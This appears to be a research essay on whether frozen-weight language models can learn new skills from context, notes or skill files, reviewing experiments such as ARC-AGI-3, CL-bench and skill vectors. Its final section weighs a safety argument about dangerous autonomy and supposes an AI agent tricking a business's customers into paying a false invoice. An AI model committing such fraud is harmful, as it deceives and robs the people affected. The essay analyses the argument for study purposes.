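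Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on successful runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, that had planned in the same way. This raised the pass rate to 60%, and reinforcement learning added two more points. Before building the training tasks, they removed every skill file that appears in *SkillsBench*. The model could not have learned those procedures in training, so it most likely became better at carrying out unfamiliar procedures.

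The ten points gained from the prompt came from better use of what the model could already do. The further 17 points, which came from changing the weights, look like a new skill. This fits Ryle's point that written rules cannot supply the ability to apply rules. The gain from the prompt shows that part of what looks like a missing skill can be a missing instruction. A researcher who saw only the first and last results would have attributed the whole 27-point gap to training.

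Some of the gap may also close as models improve. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which supplied the training examples, passed 61.7% of the tasks with the same agent software and no special training, and the open model Kimi K2.5 passed 62.5%. The smaller model had to learn to follow files about as well as those two already could. Once a model has that general ability, it can follow new files without further changes to its weights.

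## Learning an unfamiliar subject from text alone

The skill files in those experiments mostly covered kinds of work that were already in the models' training. Relying on a memory store is harder when the whole subject is new and the weights contain neither its facts nor its methods. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued in 2026 that a language model with fixed weights cannot learn such a subject, however much text it can read at once.

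### A century in a sealed data center

Byrnes distinguishes information, which is a record of what is going on and can be stored well in notes, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about the world. His main examples of learning are programs such as AlphaZero (2017), which learned chess and Go by playing millions of games against itself. Such a program has a method for choosing moves and a rule for permanently changing its weights to improve later moves. Byrnes puts the human brain in the same broad class. Learners of this kind can start from nothing, build each ability on earlier ones, and discover things nobody has shown them, as people did when they invented language, mathematics and science.

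Byrnes does not think notes can replace this process. In his view, no set of notes would save a 15-year-old the 20 years it takes to become a leading expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into GPT-5. His hardest case is a giant textbook of an entirely new science, wildly different from anything in the training data, placed in the context window of a model whose weights are frozen. He is sure that the model could not understand, criticize and build on the science.

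Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI companies to produce "a country of geniuses in a data center." Byrnes imagines sealing such a country off from the outside world for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. He thinks a population that could learn would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy. He thinks frozen language models would not, because everything they discovered would have to go back into their context windows, and they had already failed to learn the textbook's subject that way. He allows that future models might match what human geniuses could do in a minute. He also says his argument does not imply that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence.

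### Imitating someone who is learning

Byrnes doubts that language models learn how to learn by training on the writing of millions of people who were themselves learning. In his example, a small program starts out playing the Atari game Breakout at random and improves over a million rounds of weight changes. Developers train a transformer to predict every move the program makes along the way, then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes expects the transformer to imitate a player of some particular skill level, but not the process of getting better.

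Byrnes's reason is that training can only find the best predictor among those a transformer with fixed weights can compute. The Breakout program is a different network with its own rule for changing its weights, and in practice the only way to predict how it will play after many more changes is to make those changes. The transformer's own weights are fixed, so it would have to imitate the changes in its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes while reading. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updating. Byrnes accepts this for small numbers of steps but doubts it for millions.

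The same goes for imitating a person. A model can write like Joe as he is today, or like Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, because its training data includes writing by people at both stages. According to Byrnes, it cannot imitate the month of study itself, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent creating a field nobody has written about.

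This is a strong argument about a model that only predicts text, but an agent can do more. Qiu and colleagues proved that a fixed transformer can carry out any program it reads if allowed to write out enough steps. An agent with a computer can also write a Breakout learner as code and let the computer do the million updates. Byrnes considered both possibilities. He thinks that 10,000 more steps of written reasoning change nothing, and that when an agent runs a training program, the learning comes from the program. That is a fair account of where the learning happens, but the agent still ends up with a tool that plays Breakout.

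Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, not only to imitate. If the tasks are varied enough, a model may do better by exploring, noticing what worked and adjusting within its context window. Training could therefore put some of the ability to learn into the weights, but experiments are needed to measure how much it has put there.

### Reading instead of six months on the job

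In February 2026 Amodei made the opposite case to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked when a model would be able to learn what his video editors know after six months. Amodei described a model that would look through the earlier interviews, the listeners' reactions and past edits, ask Patel and his staff questions, and then do the job. He thought the main obstacle was that models were not yet reliable enough at using a computer.

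Amodei then turned to programming, where he said Anthropic's customers seldom complain that Claude has not worked at their company for a year. Patel objected that programmers have a ready-made external memory in the *codebase*, a program's full source code, and that few other jobs have anything like it. Amodei replied that this supports his point, because a new engineer may need six months to understand a codebase and the model "just did it in the context."

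Amodei says that training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning adds something like learning on the job, though "a little weaker and a little short term." As early evidence for in-context learning, he cites GPT-2, which could read a list of house sizes and prices and continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to numbers it had never seen. He thinks these two existing kinds of learning may together be enough for his "country of geniuses," and are likely to supply a large part of it. He also saw a good chance that companies would solve continual learning within a year or two.

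Patel asked why, if models learn so well in context, companies pay for training environments that teach them to use Slack. Amodei answered that the aim is to train on enough different skills that the model generalizes, rather than to cover each skill, as happened when developers moved from narrow collections of text to the whole internet. This answer is reasonable, but it means that in-context learning depends on the breadth of training, and Byrnes's textbook is designed to fall outside anything training has covered.

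Amodei and Byrnes mostly discuss different cases. A codebase is only partly new to the model. The model's weights already contain the programming language, the usual designs and the reasons programmers choose them, and the engineer spends much of the six months finding out where things are and why someone wrote them that way. Here the model is limited by information, which it can get by reading. In Byrnes's textbook example, the model lacks the underlying concepts too, so it would be limited by skill. Xu and colleagues similarly claim that text only activates rules the weights already contain.

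They also have different lengths of time in mind. Amodei is talking about replacing months of work, and his company can train a new model within the year. Byrnes's geniuses work for a century without retraining, and each discovery has to build on the last. Amodei's account of the engineer and Byrnes's account of the sealed data center could both be true. They disagree about how quickly in-context learning weakens as the subject becomes less familiar and the work takes longer.

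### How much experience fits in the window

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has estimated how much work experience a context window can hold. Developers measure windows in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. A window of a million tokens can hold ten copies of the first Harry Potter book, but only about half an hour of an agent's work if the agent records two screenshots a second at about 250 tokens each.

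Experience takes up far less space as text. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds another 60,000. The total rounds up to 100,000 tokens a day.

| Size of the window | Experience as screenshots | Experience as text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 10 billion tokens | 7.6 months, day and night | about 270 years |

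Amodei's estimate that a million tokens amount to days or weeks of human learning holds for people who mostly read and write. Patel's editors watch and listen, and if what they see is counted in screenshots, a million tokens would not cover their first morning. A model could close some of this gap by recording only the frames that matter, but it would have to know which ones those were.

A model's usable context window can also be smaller than its stated one. Epoch AI notes that models can become incoherent long before they run out of room. On Vending Bench, a benchmark where a model runs a vending machine business, some models began behaving erratically and lost large sums before their windows were full. Google DeepMind withheld a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because of the cost. Amodei called long windows an engineering problem. The chips have to store intermediate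 results for everything in the window, and a model trained on short windows may do badly with long ones.

Byrnes doubts that a frozen model could use a century of one person's thoughts even if its context window could hold them, so a large enough window would address only half of his argument. Nobody can run his textbook experiment as he describes it, because the science it requires does not exist. The closest tests give models material that is new in a narrower way.

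### A language from one grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small set of translated sentences, and had them translate to and from English. They scored the results with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the short strings of letters in a translation match those in a reference translation. The best results were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in all the materials at once, translated about as well as a person who had studied them.

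In 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the language by reading about it. They gave models either the book's example sentences with their translations, or the rest of the book, which is mostly explanation. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples. The pattern was similar for Nepali and Guarani. A small translation model that they fine-tuned on example sentences did about as well as a large one with the book in its context window. The grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

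Here the models behaved more like Logan's learners, who recall past cases, than like a student applying a rule. That fits Byrnes's expectation that a model will not really absorb a textbook. But the result is a poor guide to current models, because the models tested were from 2024 and answered with little or no reasoning, which a reader needs in order to use grammatical explanations.

### Rules that appear only in the supplied text

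*CL-bench* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, tests the use of new rules more directly. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents, which human experts wrote so that models could not have seen the contents in training. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark lists fictional legal systems, novel financial instruments and invented game rules as examples. Depending on the task, the model must reason from the new material, carry out a procedure in it, or work out a law from data.

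GPT-5.1, the best model when the benchmark came out in February 2026, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Missing information does not explain the failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) classified 17,502 of the requirements that answers had to meet and traced 95.5% of them to the task or its document. Explicit statements accounted for 71.6%, and patterns for checking an answer accounted for another 21.1%. Another 0.4% did not follow from the text, and the rest came with too little text to judge. The documents average about 10,000 tokens, so length is unlikely to be the main problem either. Twelve published methods for helping models learn from context did little better than putting the whole document in the context window.

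By the three-run test, a model that fails with all the relevant text in its context window looks limited by skill. But the missing skill may be more ordinary than grasping new concepts. *CL-bench* has about 17 requirements per task. If an answer has to meet all of them, and the model meets each one 92% of the time independently of the others, it solves only about a quarter of the tasks. A model that understands the legal system but sometimes overlooks a clause can therefore score about the same as one that never understood it. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and newer models probably do better.

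### Games whose rules the player has to discover

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that an agent must learn without being given the rules. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the ARC benchmarks to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. According to Chollet (2026), the games in this version avoid language and outside knowledge and rely only on basic ideas such as objects and movement. At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal actions, but it isn't told what the cells represent, what the actions do or how to win.

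The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play them, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

Leading AI systems scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this low score puzzled the model's developers because it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. One was the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that if a network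 stays connected when any single line is cut, some collection of its loops uses every line exactly twice.

Part of the cause was the *harness*, the software around the model. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving a record of its actions and some brief remarks. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too. The model had to work out the game again at each turn, much as H.M. forgot the start of the maze before he reached the end. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

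According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such changes if they were general settings open to every user, but not software built for the benchmark. Zeng, Wang and colleagues had gone much further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using their own software to make models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games this way, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. These scores are somewhat inflated because games that went badly got a second run and the better result counted. But the weights were unchanged, so the models already had most of the ability needed for these games, even though they had appeared to lack it.

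Since September, ARC Prize has reported results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses the developer's own settings, which preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results* with standard-harness scores for later models from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. In its list, ARC Prize does not name the harness behind Claude's higher score, but it was presumably Anthropic's own settings.

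| Model | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the two columns of results come from the same weights. Only the text and reasoning available to the model differed, which makes the results better evidence on whether a frozen model can learn. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

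The left-hand column resembles Patel's saxophone school, where each pupil inherits only what earlier pupils wrote down. Notes alone were enough for most of the score. GPT-6 Astra's notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules so far and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it made up for each game. When ARC Prize tried the model in a different harness where it could run code, it also wrote programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then others for combat and predicting patrols. The model acquired all of this procedural knowledge after release and stored it outside its weights.

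The gap between the columns also quantifies Patel's complaint about summaries. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower with notes than with its reasoning preserved, because the notes left something out. On games it solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with its reasoning preserved. It is hard to tell whether the missing information was tacit in Polanyi's sense or the model just took poor notes. The spread from 49.8% to 81.2% among models suggests that better note-taking can recover a good part of the loss.

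How far these results count against Byrnes depends on how new the games are and how long they take. People in the tests attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, and ten minutes per game is longer than the minute Byrnes grants to future models but far shorter than a career. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and their designers built them from ideas everyone has. ARC Prize does not regard a full score as proof of AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, acknowledged in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model builds symbolic models of its surroundings, which he has long said AI needs. Marcus (2026) called the robustness of that ability the key question and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

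The rise from under 1% to over 60% in half a year involved new weights. Each model's weights are frozen while it plays, but GPT-6 Astra learns much better than GPT-5.5, at least partly because of its training. Developers may have trained on games of this type once the benchmark was public, although ARC Prize holds back the games used for its official scores. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still described AI reasoning as limited to areas that training had covered. That description fits the autumn's results only if "areas" includes learning the rules of an unknown game.

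### New mathematics

A frozen model might also show that it can go beyond its training by discovering something nobody knew. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables, all hold. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, which refutes many computer scientists' assumption that every method needs time exponential in n. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

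Faisal mentions two other results from the same autumn. OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. The organizers of ARC Prize connect both results with finding goals, planning, memory and exploration, the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the fluid-flow proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen the work.

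Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. Byrnes had in mind a whole country over a century, with people building on each other's discoveries. Agents working in parallel for less than four days have little time to do that. Still, this much smaller effort answered a question mathematicians had failed to answer for generations, so his experiment no longer looks as lopsided as it did early in the year.

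These proofs show that language models can do more than return what someone has already written. They are weaker evidence about learning a new subject, because mathematics is well represented in training data and the models started with its concepts and methods. Mathematics also suits notes better than almost any other field. Anyone can write down a proved result completely, a computer can check it, and another agent can use it without having seen how it was found. An editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy has none of these advantages, which may be why Patel credits GPT-6 with solving a famous problem but does not hire it.

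The agents' weights were probably frozen during this work, as in released models, but this is uncertain. Anthropic used an internal model, and a developer with a checkable problem can train a model further between attempts, or on the problem itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve open problems in mathematics and attributes its abilities to years of work on training, but this does not establish whether the weights changed during any one project. If a company did update the weights during the work, its proof would be an example of the kind of learning that Byrnes thinks matters, and would not be evidence about frozen models.

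Researchers could come closer to Byrnes's textbook by removing one established science from a model's training data, freezing the model, and giving it a good textbook with exercises and unlimited sessions and notes. They could compare it with a second model that had the same textbook but was also trained on the exercises. The filtering would be difficult, since a subject such as quantum mechanics appears throughout chemistry and electronics, but experts could judge the answers, which they could not do for a science that nobody has invented yet.

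## Training skills into the weights

Nobody seems to have run the textbook experiment, but researchers have compared reading with training on a smaller scale, using invented facts, unfamiliar software and made-up rules. Their results matter for step 3 of the safety argument, that a frozen model cannot gain skills after its release. Freezing the weights is a serious limit only if changing them gives a model skills that it could not get by reading.

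### What each kind of training rewards

In *Knowledge is Not Enough*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained models to use software services from memory, including one that downloads Instagram posts. They first fine-tuned the models on text about the services, such as the documentation. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. If the documentation says that the download function takes an input called "link", training makes the model more likely to predict "link" there, whether or not the model can download anything.

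During reinforcement learning, the model received a user's request and tried to fulfill it, while another language model simulated the service's replies. Each attempt's score depended on whether the model's calls were in a valid format, whether they worked, and whether GPT-4.1 judged that the model had dealt with the request. Training then made the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely.

In one test, a user asked for two items from an Instagram account that turned out to be private. A model that had only been fine-tuned on texts called the right function and received an error message about the private account. It then tried three functions that did not exist and told the user that no working download function was available. A second model, with the same fine-tuning plus skills from reinforcement learning, also called the right function, received the same message for both items, and told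 the user that the account was private.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) made the contrast between ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) well known. In its navigation experiments, models trained with SFT learned the training rules but failed on new ones, while models trained with RL could apply what they had learned to new rules. Some SFT was still needed first to make the format of the models' answers stable.

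Fine-tuning can also teach skills when it uses records of good performance. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on a stronger one's successful runs, and it became better at following unfamiliar skill files. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that learning from a stronger model in this way can match or beat reinforcement learning in some cases. Reinforcement learning may also depend on earlier fine-tuning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that could solve single problems practiced solving chains of them, where each answer feeds into the next problem. They improved only if their earlier fine-tuning had included some short chains. One likely reason is that a model that never completes a chain never earns a reward to learn from. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills in this way without that preparation, so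 the question is open.

### Facts that a model has but cannot use

Tang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on documents adds facts without reliably adding the ability to use them. Reinforcement learning adds that ability but is too slow to repeat for every new document, so they looked for a way to reuse it:

1. Fine-tune a model on some source documents.
2. Train it further with reinforcement learning on questions or tasks about those documents.
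3. Subtract the weights after step 1 from the weights after step 2. The difference is the *skill vector*.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the new documents.
5. Add the skill vector to its weights.

If a weight is 0.50 after step 1 and 0.53 after step 2, its entry in the skill vector is 0.03. If the same weight is 0.47 after step 4, step 5 makes it 0.50.

The method was tested on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, which had to answer questions about short passages without seeing the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The "implications" are statements that follow from a passage and that a model writes as extra training text.

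| Training | 1 passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| Passages alone | 33.5 | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Passages and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
| Passages and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 59.4 | 49.2 |
| Passages, the model's own implications and the skill vector | 56.9 | 58.7 | 49.2 |

Training on the passages alone achieved very little. The skill vector added 17 points with a single passage, but only 8 and then 6 as the number of passages grew, and having GPT-4.1 write the implications worked just as well. Better training text can therefore make up for much of the missing ability, at least when there are many passages.

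The software services provide stronger evidence of a general skill. Tang and colleagues did the reinforcement learning only on services about movies, then added the skill vector to models fine-tuned on 20 other categories. The average success rate rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, with gains in all 20 categories, though about two-thirds of the tasks still failed. In advertising, the rate rose from zero to 16.7%. The movie tasks can't have taught the model facts about advertising services, so the vector must have contained something more general.

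The method also takes little compute. On ten long documents, models answered 32.9% of questions correctly after fine-tuning and 44.6% with the skill vector. Reinforcement learning on each new document reached 44.0% after 72 minutes per document on eight high-end chips, and 46.2% after 91 minutes.

Tang and colleagues explain this success by the geometry of the weight changes. They computed the cosine similarity between the changes made by fine-tuning and those made by reinforcement learning, and got about −0.002 in all three kinds of test. The changes are therefore almost *orthogonal* (at right angles), so adding one should barely disturb the other. They infer that the model keeps knowledge and skills largely separate. The similarity was 0.031 between two rounds of fine-tuning on different documents and 0.026 between two rounds of reinforcement learning. These figures are more than ten times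 larger but still close to zero, and unrelated changes to millions of weights are nearly always close to orthogonal.

Another of their results fits badly with the idea of separate stores. A model trained with reinforcement learning before being fine-tuned on the new documents scored 30.3%, lower than with no reinforcement learning. If the two changes did not interfere, the order should have mattered much less.

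None of these tests gave the model the documents, so much of the skill they tested was recalling them from the weights. A model with the documents in its context window doesn't need that skill. The study shows that training on texts alone is a poor way to make a model competent, but it does not show that putting the texts in the context window would have been worse.

### The same facts in the context window

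In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning a model on facts with putting the facts in its context window. They invented facts that no model could have seen before, gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash by one method or the other, and then asked it questions that used the facts in a new way.

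One set of sentences described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on versions that gave the name first, the model almost always chose the wrong name for a description, but it almost always chose the right one when the sentences were in its context window. What it learned from fine-tuning worked in only one direction, like Anderson's compiled rules.

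Reading also beat fine-tuning on most of the other tests, including simple logic, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". On some questions, though, a smaller version of the model did better after fine-tuning than when reading from its context window. Fine-tuning also worked better on reversed facts when they belonged to a larger body of related facts.

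Lampinen and colleagues could close most of the gap by having a model read the training facts and write out restatements, reversals and conclusions, then fine-tuning on the enlarged set. This often worked better than having the model read the original facts in its prompt. Much as in Anderson's account of human learners, the model first worked out the consequences from text, and training then let it use them without the text.

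A smaller experiment by Lampinen and colleagues tested a procedure instead of facts. The model had to transform formulas by invented rules resembling those of calculus. For example, 35^x became x^35, and the sine function became "meep". With few examples, the model did better by reading them than by fine-tuning on them. Adding examples barely improved the results from reading, but the results from fine-tuning kept improving. The model did about as well on unseen combinations of functions as on familiar ones, whichever way it had learned. Xu and colleagues expect retrieval to fall behind on unseen combinations, but these results showed no sign of this. The experiment is preliminary, though, and answers were scored on how much they overlapped with the correct ones, not on whether they were right.

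### Lessons in a second model

In *ParamMem*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) got better results from lessons trained into weights than from lessons stored as text. Their agents tried each problem up to five times and wrote down after each failure what had gone wrong. Some agents could also retrieve records of similar problems they had already solved. Others received advice from a separate small model fine-tuned on thousands of problems paired with lists of likely mistakes.

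With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, the success rate on a programming benchmark was 59.2% with a single attempt, 76.2% with the agent's own notes, 79.6% with retrieved records and 82.9% with the adviser. The adviser also did better than retrieved records on questions that require combining facts from several passages (78.3% against 72.0%). In competition mathematics, retrieved records did better than the adviser (73.0% against 68.0%), and using both gave 75.5%.

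Yao and colleagues think the adviser helped because its suggestions were more varied, whereas agents reflecting on their own failures tend to repeat themselves. But the comparison favored the adviser, which had trained on thousands of extra problems, while the records covered only problems from the test. The agent received the advice as text in its context window, so its own weights never changed. Their claim about transfer is that a small adviser can help a larger agent. They did not test whether lessons carry over to new kinds of task, and the gain was small. On a harder programming benchmark, an agent with 80 billion weights scored 61.3% with an adviser a tenth its size, 62.0% with the records and 63.3% with both.

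The results are compatible because the two studies trained models on different things. Lampinen and colleagues mostly trained a model on statements and then asked it to use them in a way it had not practiced. The adviser trained on thousands of examples of the job it would do, reading a problem and listing the likely mistakes. Training seems to improve whatever the examples show and does much less for other uses of the same information. Text in the context window is more flexible because the model can work out a new use when it needs one. Moving a fact from text into the weights can therefore make it less useful. But a procedure that a model will repeat thousands of times is worth training in, provided there are enough examples of it in use.

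### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model on a useful new task can damage its ability to do an old one. For example, suppose a network multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Both weights are 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the inputs 1 and 1 (task A). Task B is to output 3 for the inputs 1 and 0. Since the second input is 0, w₂ has no effect on the output, and training on task B changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now gets task B right but outputs 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would be right for both tasks, but training reaches them only if it also includes examples of task A.

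Developers avoid much of this damage before release by mixing many kinds of training data, but repeating the whole process for each day's experience is impractical. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, storing experience in weights inherently causes this damage, because each addition changes numbers that everything else stored there depends on. Adding to a text store leaves the old notes intact, though they become harder to find.

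How much a model forgets depends on the training method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than fine-tuning when both brought models to similar performance on a new task. The models forgot more the further their answers on the new task had moved from their original ones. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, while fine-tuning can pull the model towards text very unlike its own.

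In *self-distillation*, a model learns from its own answers instead of someone else's text. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) shows one copy of the model a demonstration and trains a second copy, without the demonstration, to answer the same way. When a model learned three skills one after another, ordinary fine-tuning quickly damaged the earlier ones, but self-distillation let the skills accumulate. Another remedy is to give each kind of experience its own small set of extra weights. In *PEAM* (2026), agents in the video game Minecraft completed 69.7% of long tasks this way, compared with 48.5% with one shared set and 42.4% when training changed all the model's weights. Each figure comes from only 33 attempts, so the true differences could be much smaller.

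### Notes and training in a changing world

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B as its tasks or the world change. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights unchanged and improve written instructions instead.

In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA improved quickly on finance and then lost almost all the gain after moving on to biology. ACE, which edits a list of notes item by item, was slightly steadier but also fell back. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three. However, GEPA and ACE gave the model the same instructions for every task. An agent with a separate skill file for each subject could have kept its finance instructions intact, so the result is weaker evidence against memory stores in general.

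Another test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and a control group of facts that had not. The written instructions captured the most changes but also made the model worse on the control facts. With self-distillation, the model learned few of the changes and got even worse on the control facts, where its score roughly halved. Reinforcement learning was the best of the methods that change the weights. The damage to the control facts largely disappeared when the researchers removed edits that had changed only formatting or wording. The model still did not learn the new facts through self-distillation, so that method does seem slow to replace old information, which a text store can update by changing one line.

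In the third test, the model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their share prices would rise. Self-distillation did best on future years, with about 62% accuracy, while written instructions fitted past years but failed on later ones. The 62% was measured when only one future year was left, with 50 test reports, so it amounts to about 31 correct predictions, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

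In the fourth setting, agents carried out linked steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Notes from earlier runs raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the smaller model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success rate from zero to 40%. Both kinds of update worked in this setting, which was the closest to real use, but almost every attempt at a ten-step task failed.

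These results come from small models, and Qwen3-8B ran with its written reasoning turned off. Since larger models use notes better, the ranking might differ for a leading model. *Route to Remember* (2026) recommends combining the two approaches when an agent has to remember facts about a user. Memory in the weights did well on recent material, but it lost older facts and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. The proposed system answers from the weights first, then checks the answer against a text store.

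### Skills that arrive with the next release

Developers already change the weights regularly by releasing new models, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this may be enough. Between releases, an agent keeps short notes that always stay in its context window, and longer documentation that it can look up. In the essay's example, half of a million-token window is free for notes, and the agent adds 10,000 tokens a day, so the space lasts 50 days. By then a better model is available to take over the notes and compress them. The notes supply information about a particular job, and each release brings more general ability. The essay also suggests training models to write good notes by scoring each model on how well a fresh copy does with its notes.

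One commenter replied that notes cannot teach difficult skills, arguing that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context window but cannot learn to play like the best humans from as many games as they have seen. The essay's author answered that Claude can play a newly invented game after reading its rules, and could improve by recording its mistakes for the next session. The results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support the author, but those games take minutes to learn, while chess takes years to master. Xu and colleagues claim that text only activates what the weights already contain, which would explain why notes might not teach harder skills. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that changing the weights could create new concepts.

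The same commenter's second point seems harder to answer. Developers don't train the next release on a particular user's context, so it will be better in general but won't have learned the skills that the last one needed for that user's job. If those skills are tacit, the notes won't contain them either. Training on companies' records could help, but another commenter pointed out that businesses often cannot allow it. A company could instead fine-tune its own copy, as Greenblatt suggested for Patel's podcast, but it would have to repeat the training whenever it switched to a better model. The essay gives this as a reason to prefer notes.

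## Whether dangerous autonomy depends on new skills

A frozen model that cannot gain skills after its release is still dangerous if it already has the skills it needs to do harm. The safety argument therefore depends on its last step, that dangerous autonomy requires gaining new ones. How plausible that step is depends on what "new" means:

1. A skill can be *new to the model*. The weights do not support it, so the model fails at the task even with every relevant document in its context window. Patel's saxophone pupils are in this position.
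2. A skill can be a *new combination* of abilities the model already has.
3. A skill can be *new to everyone*, because no person or machine has had it before.

An agent that set out to trick Rossi's customers into paying a false invoice would have to copy the layout of an invoice, write a polite letter and choose a believable date. Models do all of this every day for honest businesses, so the fraud would require at most a new combination of skills they already have.

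If step 4 is about skills that are new to everyone, it is almost certainly false. Criminals and armies do most of their damage with methods others have used before. Some attacks depend on a discovery, such as a flaw in a program that its makers have not noticed. But the discovery is a piece of information, and finding it may take only ordinary skill at reading programs and unusual patience. Similarly, nobody knew the new algorithm for 3-SAT before October 2026, but the Claude model that found its core may have used only mathematical skills it already had.

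If "new skill" means a new combination of existing abilities, step 4 is mostly true, since few ambitious projects repeat an earlier one exactly. But then step 3 is false, because frozen models do combine their abilities in new ways. In the experiment with invented calculus rules, for example, Gemini handled unseen combinations about as well as familiar ones after only reading the examples. The argument sounds convincing partly because "new skill" can mean a new combination in step 4 and a skill new to the model in step 3, but the conclusion follows only if the term means the same thing in both steps.

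The version of the claim worth testing is therefore that serious harm requires skills that are new to the model, meaning skills that the developers' training left out and that no document can supply. Whether this is true may differ between hacking, laboratory work and AI research, and it can change with every release.

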